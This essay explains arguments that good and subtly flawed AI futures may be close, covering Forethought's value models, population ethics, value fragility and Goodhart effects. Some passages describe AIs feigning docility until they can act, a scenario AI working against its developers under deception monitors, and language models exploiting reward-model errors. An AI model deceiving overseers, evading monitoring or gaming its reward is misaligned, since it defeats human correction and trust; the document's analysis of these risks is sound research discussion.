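# How Close Good and Subtly Bad Outcomes from Advanced AI May Be

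## The argument and what it means for two outcomes to be close

Most writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns obvious disasters, such as human extinction or a worldwide dictatorship. A smaller body of work looks at futures that avoid these disasters but still go badly wrong. Some of it suggests that a good future and a seriously flawed one could be close, so that small differences in how people build AI, delegate work to it or write rules for its use would determine which one happens.

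Two futures could have the same technology and the same wealth. In both, disease is rare, nobody needs to work, and most minds are digital, meaning they are computer programs that have experiences, assuming such programs are possible. The law protects these minds in one future, while in the other their owners may do what they like with them, as owners of software do now. A human citizen could live a long and happy life in either and think little about the difference. Yet if digital minds vastly outnumber people, their treatment may matter more than everything the two futures have in common. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this case among others to argue that a rich and peaceful world could lose most of its value because of a single flaw.

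In *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post of April 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched a looser pair, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", which rest on similar technical assumptions. In both, AI remains a tool and changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In Futurama it reduces poverty and widens access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia governments and companies use it for surveillance, a tiny elite collects the gains while many people lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on human subordinates who might refuse an order. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether to judge modern civilisation by its escape from poverty or by its inequalities. People with different standards can disagree in this way about a single future, so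 judging whether two futures are close requires applying the same standard to both.

### Terms and stages

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition to 1997 and quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, a level no single human has reached.

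The choice of definition affects when AGI arrives more than it affects the argument. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

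Superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The phrase "nearly every" matters because generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do other tasks, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

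Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims that its designers or society intend. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the technical side as developing methods that make AI systems more controllable, so that they do what the user wants without undesirable side effects. An AI can be perfectly aligned with a foolish or selfish group, so successful alignment doesn't guarantee that the aims are good.

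The argument divides AI development into three stages according to who makes the decisions. In the early stage, people still make most of them and can change course. In the middle stage, AIs do much of the research and other consequential work. In the late stage, people, AIs or both decide on lasting rules, how to divide resources and which values will guide the future. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, covers all three stages in a few years. It begins with unreliable AI agents. By 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has automated coding, and its researchers watch AIs do their former jobs. In one of the two endings, the United States and a rival Chinese AI agree on how to divide resources in deep space, which is clearly a late-stage decision. Real events need not follow this order, since a government could write a permanent rule while people still do most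 of the work.

### What counts as a subtly bad outcome

A subtly bad outcome is a seriously flawed future without extinction or open oppression, and its inhabitants may even approve of it. People disagree about which futures fit this description. Aaronson and Barak, who wrote *Five Worlds of AI* together, have since judged rather similar futures differently. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050* (February 2026), Aaronson imagined a single benevolent super-AI that meets every material need and stops people from harming one another or building a dangerous rival to it. He granted that something would be lost, since civilisation would no longer need humans to build or defend it, but said that given the realistic alternatives, "I would accept it in a heartbeat". Barak wrote in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a future under the control of AI, or of a small unelected group,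 is not a good future even if people are materially well off.

These verdicts may conflict less than they appear to. Aaronson compares his future with the alternatives he thinks likely, while Barak asks whether such a future is good at all. Forethought has a scale that separates such comparisons. Extinction is worth 0, and a best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, is worth 1. The values are defined by gambles, so a future worth 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Some moral views do not fit the scale because they hold that certain outcomes cannot be compared.

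For views that do fit, there are two grades of subtly bad outcome. An outcome *falls far short* if its value is above 0 but far below 1. It is *bad outright* if its value is below 0, so that no future at all would have been better. Writers use "dystopia" for both, which obscures the difference. A world that falls far short can still be a lovely place to live. Forethought argues that even a "common-sense utopia" of free and happy people might fall far short.

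The world that treats digital minds as property could either fall far short or be bad outright. It falls far short if the minds lead pleasant lives that are much worse than they could have been, and it is bad outright if their suffering exceeds all the good around it. This difference also affects what to do now. Preventing extinction is still worthwhile if the future is likely to fall far short, but someone who expects it to be bad outright has no such reason to want humanity to reach it.

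### Three kinds of closeness

Two outcomes are close *in causes* if a small earlier change would have led to one instead of the other. Nielsen recalls that on at least two occasions a single person, first Vasili Arkhipov and later Stanislav Petrov, chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. The world after such an exchange would have been obviously very different from the actual one.

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on the same kind of closeness. Researchers suspect that OpenBrain's most advanced AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to slow down. Two changed votes would have reversed the majority. In the ending where the company races on, the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, a committee controls an obedient superintelligence and uses it in a way that is largely good for the world. The racing ending was written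 first, as the more plausible one, and the slowdown was then worked out from the same branching point. The vote therefore illustrates closeness in causes, but it is not evidence that real outcomes will depend on a vote. Branching is also common in scenario writing. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, gives each of its five scenarios two endings.

Barak doubts that a bad outcome would have one decisive moment. Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the reason will be a "hot mess" of many factors, none catastrophic alone. The world war that began in 1914 came about in a similar way, when structural tensions and one trigger produced a war that no party had intended. Removing any one factor might not change the outcome. Closeness in causes would then be hard to find even in hindsight, and some bad outcomes would not have it.

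Two futures are close *in description* when they differ in one feature, as the two worlds of digital minds do. They can still have very different causes. In one world, for example, every major country might have treated digital minds as property for a century, and its courts, firms and pension funds might all depend on the practice. A world that protects digital minds would differ from that one in a single respect, but only a long and different history would have produced it. The two worlds would also be easy to tell apart, since anyone could read their laws.

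Outcomes are close *in appearance* when observers cannot tell which of them they are in. Another of Aaronson and Barak's worlds, "Paperclipalypse", ends with superintelligent AIs wiping out humanity, either because they oppose human existence or because they are indifferent to it. If the AIs cannot yet carry out their plan, they pretend to be docile tools, and during that time Paperclipalypse looks like Futurama to the people living in it. Yet the AIs in the two worlds may have entirely different goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of superintelligence, argued in a comment on the post that goals whose best outcome includes happy humans are too rare for training to produce by coincidence. If he is right, a slight adjustment would not have turned one kind of AI into the other.

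In all of these examples the outcomes are far apart in value, so no kind of closeness implies that two futures are about equally good. The reverse inference fails as well, because futures can differ enormously in description and all be acceptable. *Very different very adequate outcomes* makes the point with a formula for an AI's goal:

U(q) = q·U_p + (1 − q)·U_h

Here U_p measures how far people's preferences are satisfied, U_h measures their pleasure, and q sets the weight between the two. With q at 5%, people are generally content and get what they want as long as it does not make them unhappy. With q at 95%, they get whatever they want unless it causes huge misery. These settings could produce very different worlds over the whole future of the universe, but none is a disaster like those a randomly chosen goal might bring.

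This is a good reason not to treat every difference as a danger, but "adequate" is a lower bar than "near the best". Forethought notes that theories of wellbeing with much the same practical implications today would diverge for a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds. If conscious experience is all that matters, a world devoted mainly to satisfying preferences could waste most of its resources. A range of q that seems safe to someone worried about disaster can therefore seem risky to someone worried about falling far short of the best outcome.

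### The four premises

The argument that a good future and a subtly bad one may be separated by small differences has four premises:

1. Futures that differ little in description can differ greatly in value.
2. Strong optimisation can turn small errors in goals into large losses.
3. Some early differences grow and then persist.
4. People may notice the difference too late to correct it.

The premises come from separate literatures, and no standard text combines them. The claim about value comes from moral philosophers who study the long-run future, and the claim about errors in goals comes from AI safety research. The claim that early differences persist draws on economic and historical work on path dependence, the way results can depend on the order of earlier events, and on more recent writing about AI and permanent institutions. The worry about noticing too late comes partly from studies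 of AI deception and partly from philosophy, since people may approve of a flawed world.

Each premise has opponents. Someone might reject the claim about value because they think a wide range of free and prosperous futures are all nearly as good as possible. Forethought calls such moral views "easygoing" and finds it surprisingly difficult to construct a plausible one, though it does not rule them out.

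The dispute over goals is about what a trained AI would want and how hard it would pursue it. Optimising strongly means searching widely for whatever scores best by some measure. In the comment on *Five Worlds of AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI with thousands of small desires. Most are easy to satisfy, but a tenth of them call for using up all the nearby galaxies, and the outcome that best satisfies them all together does not include people living well. On this view, having many goals instead of one would not make the AI safe. Barak answered that desires on that scale need explaining. He argued that most humans recoil from any goal, however noble, that would consume even the Earth's resources, and that an AI facing an uncertain future would have its own reasons to conserve other species, because it could never rule out that they would prove useful. His reply counts against the extreme case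 more than against the premise, which requires only that an AI pursue a slightly wrong goal hard enough to crowd out something important.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes one way an outcome could persist in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Decision-makers could write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and store copies of the original system in several places. They could reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. Such a constitution could last indefinitely, which would be an example of "lock-in".

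But a difference must usually grow before preserving it matters, and errors can shrink instead. Barak treats the misalignment of AIs that help to build their own successors as a quantity that changes continuously. He finds it hard to believe that its rate of change will be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, and he is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough investment. By that reasoning, small differences matter only near the point where growth turns into decline. Well to the declining side of that point, errors die out whatever their initial size.

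The suspicious researchers in *AI 2027* have tools that raise an alarm when the AI seems to be thinking about deception, but the tools also raise false alarms, and the committee has to decide without proof. Barak expects better warning because he thinks present models fail in ways related to their assigned task rather than by pursuing hidden plans, which lets developers use some AIs to watch others. But this kind of monitoring is meant to catch AIs that depart from their instructions, so it would miss the problem if AIs faithfully carried out a mistaken policy on digital minds.

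The premises must all hold for the same pair of futures. The endings of *AI 2027* are close in causes, but one of them is extinction, which is not subtle. The two worlds of digital minds differ in one feature and perhaps greatly in value, and their human citizens might never notice a problem. But whether a small choice at the early, middle or late stage could decide between those two worlds depends on how goals and institutions develop.

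## How one flaw can cost a good future most of its value

Most of a future's value might depend on a single feature, such as how digital minds are treated. If such features were rare, people could deal with them one at a time. In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that they are common. They conclude that unless someone deliberately aimed at the best outcomes, only a narrow range of the futures open to a surviving humanity would achieve most of the value possible.

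### Measuring a future by gambles

A best feasible future is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, and has a value of 1 on Forethought's scale. The percentile is based on the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign if they knew far more than anyone does now but still couldn't predict chaotic events. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

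Since gambles define these values, a future is mostly great only if it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Many futures that sound wonderful might not be that good. The 50% threshold has no special importance, since a rise in value from 10% to 20% is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

The scale ranks prospects by how good they are, but this does not settle what anyone should do. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, allows that a person might hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction and still think it very wrong to take that risk on behalf of others.

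### Common-sense utopia with one thing changed

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most moral outlooks should regard the present world as deeply flawed. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on factory farms, and this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing from modern growth. Socialists, environmentalists, religious conservatives and opponents of abortion each see a different catastrophe in it. But perhaps wealth and better technology will remove the faults that matter, and people will then need only freedom.

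To test this idea, Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it, join any of a wide range of cultures, and do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

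Suppose that the digital minds in this world are owned but content. Someone who cares only about suffering would not object. But if death is bad in itself, and switching off or heavily altering a digital mind counts as death, then owners may be causing deaths on an enormous scale. Others would object to owning a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work, or to the inequality between humans and digital minds. Giving the minds full rights is also risky. They could multiply quickly, become the majority of voters and end up controlling most of society. Someone who thinks distinctively human values matter most would see that as losing almost everything of value.

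A change in the prevailing theory of wellbeing could do as much damage. Hedonists think only good and bad experiences count. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, and preference theorists care whether people get what they want. Engineers who could design new minds might build "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. An objective-list theorist could see a universe of such machines as almost worthless, while a hedonist might think it wasteful to fill the universe with striving, accomplished people who are only moderately happy.

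Population size divides moral views even more sharply. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set out the standard formulas. For N people with average wellbeing W, they are:

- total view: V = N × W
- critical-level view: V = N × (W − c), where c is the level a life must exceed to make the world better
- average view: V = W

Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people at wellbeing 100 or 10 trillion people at wellbeing 2. On the total view, the larger population is twice as good, at 20 trillion units against 10 trillion. On a critical-level view with c = 5, which subtracts 5 from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results, the smaller population is worth 9.5 trillion and the larger one is worth −30 trillion, which is worse than having nobody at all. On the average view, the smaller population is fifty times as good as the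 larger one. The people in either future might be glad to be alive and see nothing wrong.

Permitting some suffering can have a similar effect. A liberal society might let one life in a thousand be miserable, because preventing it would mean interfering with people's choices. If misery and happiness of equal intensity cancel out, that society loses 0.2% of its value. If misery counts a thousand times as heavily, its total value falls just below zero.

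Some of this is ordinary moral disagreement, which would not support the first premise by itself, because the premise is about two futures judged by one standard. A hedonist would see no loss in a future without autonomy if people were just as happy. But for a hedonist to consider that future great, the right beings must still exist, in the right numbers, with enough happiness and little enough suffering. Each moral standard has its own set of requirements. These also conflict between standards, so for many of these choices no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views.

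### Adding and multiplying

How much a single failure costs depends on how the features combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they may multiply. Each of n features gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If a future's value is the product of its scores on five features, and each score is 0.9, the value is 0.59. If one score then falls to 0.1, the value falls to 0.066, a loss of almost nine-tenths. In an additive model, where the value is the average of the scores, the same failure lowers it from 0.9 to 0.74, a loss of less than a fifth.

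A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in one feature is a large failure, whereas a fall to 0.85 would reduce the future's value by less than 6%. The model therefore supports the claim that futures alike in all but one feature can differ greatly in value, but it gives no reason to think that a slight error in that feature would be ruinous. Slight errors in many features do compound, since twenty features at 0.9 give a value of only 0.12.

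To estimate how common good futures would be, the paper draws each score independently at random, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. With five features, the mean value is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. The paper's illustration takes the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future, but its stricter definition uses the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64. Under that definition, a mostly-great future needs a value of 0.32, half of 0.64, and roughly one future in 160 reaches it.

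This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the scores are independent and that they multiply. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill calculates that if the five scores always rise and fall together, the mean of their product increases from 1/32 to 1/6, although no single feature scores higher on average. The table extends the comparison to the additive model.

| How the five features combine | Mean value | Best feasible value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
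|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Real features are probably correlated to some degree. A society that reasons well about digital minds is likely to reason well about population ethics too, and a careless one may get both wrong. MacAskill points out that, because of this correlation, one decision-maker who might get everything right could be better than many who would each get some things right, even if the single decision-maker did slightly worse on each feature on average. He finds this intriguing but says it needs careful handling, given the "terrible track record" of centralised power.

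Multiplication fits some moral views exactly. On the total view, value is the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation of machines that feel nothing is worth nothing. The fit is less clear for views with several separate goods. Forethought compares a future with one flaw to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain. Such a person's wellbeing may well be closer to the median than to that of the best lives, which is a large loss, but few people would put it at nine-tenths. The essay also notes that personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many causes multiplied together, but this doesn't show that happiness, autonomy and diversity combine in the same way to make a future good. The model also can't represent futures that are bad outright, as opposed to far short of the best, because multiplying scores between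 0 and 1 never gives a negative value.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. If value is the product of very many fragile factors, people who try to improve the future will still get many of them wrong. Even a tenfold improvement might only raise its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. Shulman thinks more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining systematically put things right, so it would matter more to prevent a disaster from derailing those worlds. MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there were five. People could also concentrate on cases in which society has got all but one thing right. In the five-feature example, correcting that one thing raises the value from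 0.066 to 0.59.

### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model is only an illustration. In its more general argument, Forethought classifies moral views by how many possible futures would be mostly great according to each view. A view is "fussy" if few would be and "easygoing" if many would. Roughly, a view is fussy if it implies that the chance of a mostly-great future is below 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

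On a linear view, such as the total view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, assuming nobody put the other galaxies to very good use. Common-sense utopia, which occupies a single solar system, would achieve far less.

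Even a civilisation that used every galaxy could fall far short of the best possible future if it used them for the wrong things. "No Easy Eutopia" suggests that value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few uses are vastly better than almost all the rest. The direct evidence is modest. In one survey it cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though it treats this as probable hyperbole. The paper's argument from uncertainty is better. Someone who thinks a fat tail is merely possible should still use a fat-tailed distribution, because averaging over the possibilities leaves some chance of extremely valuable uses. The best use might be a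 brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If so, a universe of free and flourishing people could be spending nearly all its resources on something much less valuable.

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, and that is one reason to think that value has an upper limit, which it approaches more and more slowly as good things accumulate. On such a bounded view, a near-best future might seem easy to reach, because humanity could get near the limit without using all available resources.

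But if the limit applies to the whole universe, bounded views are nearly linear in practice. The universe is so large that it very probably contains many other civilisations, so everything humanity does would move its total value along only a tiny stretch of the curve, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for moral views on which the value of a world is not a sum. On the average view, suppose N people with average wellbeing W join M others, whose average is A and whom the choice does not affect. The overall average then changes by

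N × (W − A) / (N + M)

When M is enormous, the denominator is almost the same whatever N is, so the options rank by N × (W − A). This is the critical-level formula with A in place of c, so population size matters again. How large M must be depends on the populations being compared. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past animals, is at least substantially larger than present humanity. But a future population spread over many galaxies could be far larger than the number of animals that have ever lived on Earth, so for the largest futures the result probably holds only if the background population also includes distant aliens.

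An easygoing view must therefore put a limit on the difference that humanity makes, and the limit must be low enough to reach. Its implications depend on how it combines good and bad things. Let g be the quantity of goods, b the quantity of bads, and f a function that flattens out for large amounts of good. The view can apply f to goods and bads separately, giving f(g) + f(−b), or jointly to the difference between them, giving f(g − b). With 10 units of good and 1 of bad, the separate version gives f(10) + f(−1) and the joint version gives f(9).

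If goods and bads are valued separately, a tiny proportion of bads can cancel much of a future's value. Suppose the maximum value is 1, a common-sense utopia around a single star reaches 0.5, and bads count as heavily as goods. Now suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach but puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. That is a whole star system of bads, enough to subtract at least 0.5. The goods contribute just under 1, so the total is below 0.5 and the future is not mostly great.

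One part in 10²² of today's global wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. But the flaw is large in absolute terms. It contains as much bad as common-sense utopia contains good, which could mean a hundred billion people in misery at any time. This makes the verdict seem less strange. Still, two such civilisations would use their resources in almost the same way, and only one would be mostly great. This supports the first premise more directly than the product model does, but only for people who accept both a low limit and separate counting. With a higher limit, one bad star system would matter less, but the view would be closer to linear.

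The joint version does seem easygoing, since a large civilisation could contain a significant fraction of bads and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill have several objections to it, including "scale tipping". A future might contain a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by other galaxies of happiness, plus a single star with a common-sense utopia. Because only the balance counts, this future is mostly great. Without the one star, it would be no better than extinction. So even on the most forgiving view they find, some futures with very similar descriptions differ greatly in value.

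Every view that limits the difference humanity makes faces another objection. On such a view, one option can be better than another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. A further problem is how to value very bad futures. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and human extinction starts to look desirable. If there is a limit, then in a world already near it, it could be worth accepting a 50% chance of vastly more suffering in exchange for a 50% chance of enough happiness to offset the suffering already there.

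OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. This avoids scale tipping, because one more happy galaxy among a great many barely changes either number. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed this type of view. He said that it too must count only the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. He added that it would probably also favour near-term extinction. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses.

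The objections count against easygoing views but don't refute them. Linear views have strange implications too, such as the 0.001% gamble, and the summary itself mentions theorems showing that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every condition that seems obvious. A strange implication is therefore a weak reason to drop one view for another.

Forethought rejects averaging a future's value across views when we are unsure which view is right, because this method gives the gap between extinction and the best feasible future the same importance on every view. In its example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on three equally likely views. The average is about 0.53, so this utopia would count as mostly great. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, the discovery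 would have cut the weight of the unbounded view by the same factor, which seems absurd.

Other methods give the unbounded view more weight, but they lead to different choices. The essay compares a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and 5% each of eutopia and extinction, with a risky one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the safe option. A method that gives each view's values the same statistical spread favours it slightly. A third method, which compares the views in pairs, strongly favours the risky option. The essay draws no strong conclusions from such comparisons, which seems right, but this leaves its case against easygoing views weaker for someone torn between several moral views than for someone who has settled on one.

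### Objections to measuring against the best case

Common judgements about gambles conflict with the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best case and otherwise leads to extinction within a few centuries. Their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee. This preference implies only that common-sense utopia has more than a tenth of the best case's value. To count it as mostly great, one would also have to judge it at least as good as a 50% chance of the best case, and many people probably would. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the intuition is mistaken, because subtle flaws are easy to introduce and most plausible moral views are fussy. This reply is weakened by the fact that their objections to the easygoing view also rest on intuitions. Someone who is surer about the gamble than about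 scale tipping could reasonably accept the easygoing view instead.

The scale can also make good futures sound bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread With Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that there may be a "missing mood" in how the series describes value. A future worth 10⁻⁵ as much as the best feasible one sounds barren, but it could be free of all the harm and pain in the present world, and its joy and discovery would be real. A low score may reflect how good the best feasible future is more than how well people live.

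The linear views that make the target look narrowest also face a more technical problem. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the available evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected sum of value in humanity's future is undefined. This can happen when extreme outcomes are likely enough that no stable average exists. People who rank options by expected total value alone would then have to accept that no real option is ever better than another. It would still make sense to call one definite future a thousand times as good as another, because the problem is with comparing uncertain options. But the usual argument for caring about small chances of enormous value would need a different basis.

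Forethought compares the search for eutopia to a voyage to an uninhabited island. In the discussion thread, a participant named Rafael agreed that most plausible moral views are fussy, but preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, with no fixed destination. Since the series suggests that humanity will probably miss the island, Rafael proposed improving the ship so that it moves reliably towards better regions. Rafael also cited *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, which discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

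Moorhouse accepted that the island analogy was confusing. He denied that anyone should do whatever maximises the chance of a great future, since that could mean concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. He treats making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and the action with the highest expected value may still be wrong. He hopes that aiming high and improving things step by step will lead to similar policies in practice. For example, concentrated power looks bad from both perspectives. This answers the practical worry fairly well, but people would still have to choose between a nearby improvement and the route to something better when Gaus's conflict arises.

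A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse lists some coherent grounds for optimism. The processes that guide the future might converge on what is truly valuable, or on what a person would value after ideal reflection. Someone with modest wants might need only a small part of the universe to go their way, with trade keeping the rest free of anything repugnant. Moorhouse thinks these positions are less secure than they first appear but "not totally doomed". The aircraft comparison is also limited, because engineers can tell when a machine fails to fly, while people in a flawed utopia might have no comparable test.

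## How small errors in an AI's goals become large

Engineers can redesign an aircraft that fails to fly, but people might get no second attempt if a powerful AI pursued a slightly wrong idea of a good future. It therefore matters how much harm a slight error can do. The second premise, that strong optimisation can turn small errors in goals into large losses, is true of only some kinds of error.

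### Value fragility

Yudkowsky gave the problem its usual name in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of making a discovery or finding a lover but not care whether either had really happened. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, though not that this is true of every value. He doesn't object to a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible aims, but he expects that a future without values inherited from humans would be dull.

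Each of these examples leaves out a whole component of value, which is a large change in one respect. Yudkowsky has also claimed, more broadly, that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this claim in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024).

Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be quite low in value for the other. An agent's "values" here are what it would endorse after reflection. Carlsmith separates this from the claim that agents with slightly different desires and convictions will endorse different values once they have reflected. Either claim could be true without the other. Two people might start with very different desires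 and convictions but reason their way to exactly the same values, so fragility would not apply to them. Or they might end up with slightly different values but be almost as happy with each other's ideal future as with their own. A person should expect to find other people's ideal futures nearly worthless only if both claims are true.

Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for the fragility of value applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that correspond to nothing real, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures might be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with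 bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. People's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that people should not trust their own future selves, since reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. If he is right, small differences in values do not always ruin a heavily optimised future, and whatever limits the damage from differences between humans might also limit it with some AIs.

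### Choosing by a slightly wrong score

The reason to expect fragility comes from the Goodhart effect, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone strongly optimises it. Suppose an AI considers a million plans and carries out the one with the highest score, where

score = true value + error

True value and error vary independently from plan to plan, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the million plans has an expected true value of about 4.9. The AI chooses the plan with the highest score, which is about 6.9 on average. Since true value and error have the same spread, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen plan's expected true value is about 3.4. The score is about twice the plan's true value, but the AI still does much better than by choosing at random,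 which gives 0 on average.

If the error is a tenth as large, the loss almost disappears and the chosen plan is worth about 4.8. But the typical size of the error matters less than how often extreme errors occur. Extreme errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, than in a bell curve. The last column of the table shows the expected true value of the chosen plan when errors follow that t-distribution, scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.1.

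| Plans searched | No error | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Normal error, standard deviation 0.1 | Heavy-tailed error, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 | about 1 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 0.06 |

When the AI searches a thousand plans, the heavy-tailed error does almost no harm. When it searches a billion, the largest error is typically around 70, more than ten times the true value of the best plan. The AI then picks a plan with a very large error, and such a plan is on average hardly better than one picked at random. Only the number of plans changes between the rows of that column, and the scoring rule stays the same. Someone who tested this AI on a thousand plans would therefore conclude that its goal was nearly perfect.

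The quality of an average plan depends on the options the AI can choose from. If people drew up the list, the average plan may be acceptable. But extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, and Carlsmith describes the worry that the slightly wrong goal and the true one are no longer correlated in that space. If so, a world that scored as high as possible on the wrong goal would be no better, in expectation, than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless. Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation disappears.

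### What the theorems assume

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare or rate sample answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually also penalise the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour, hoping to keep it where the scores are reliable.

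If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may fail completely. A language model could give its usual answers almost all the time and, very rarely, one that the reward model enormously overrates. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high, even though its behaviour had hardly changed and its answers were no more useful than before. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit.

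Independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but affect only middling answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Almost all the very highest scores go to these answers, so the expected true value never gets far above 1, however strict the selection.

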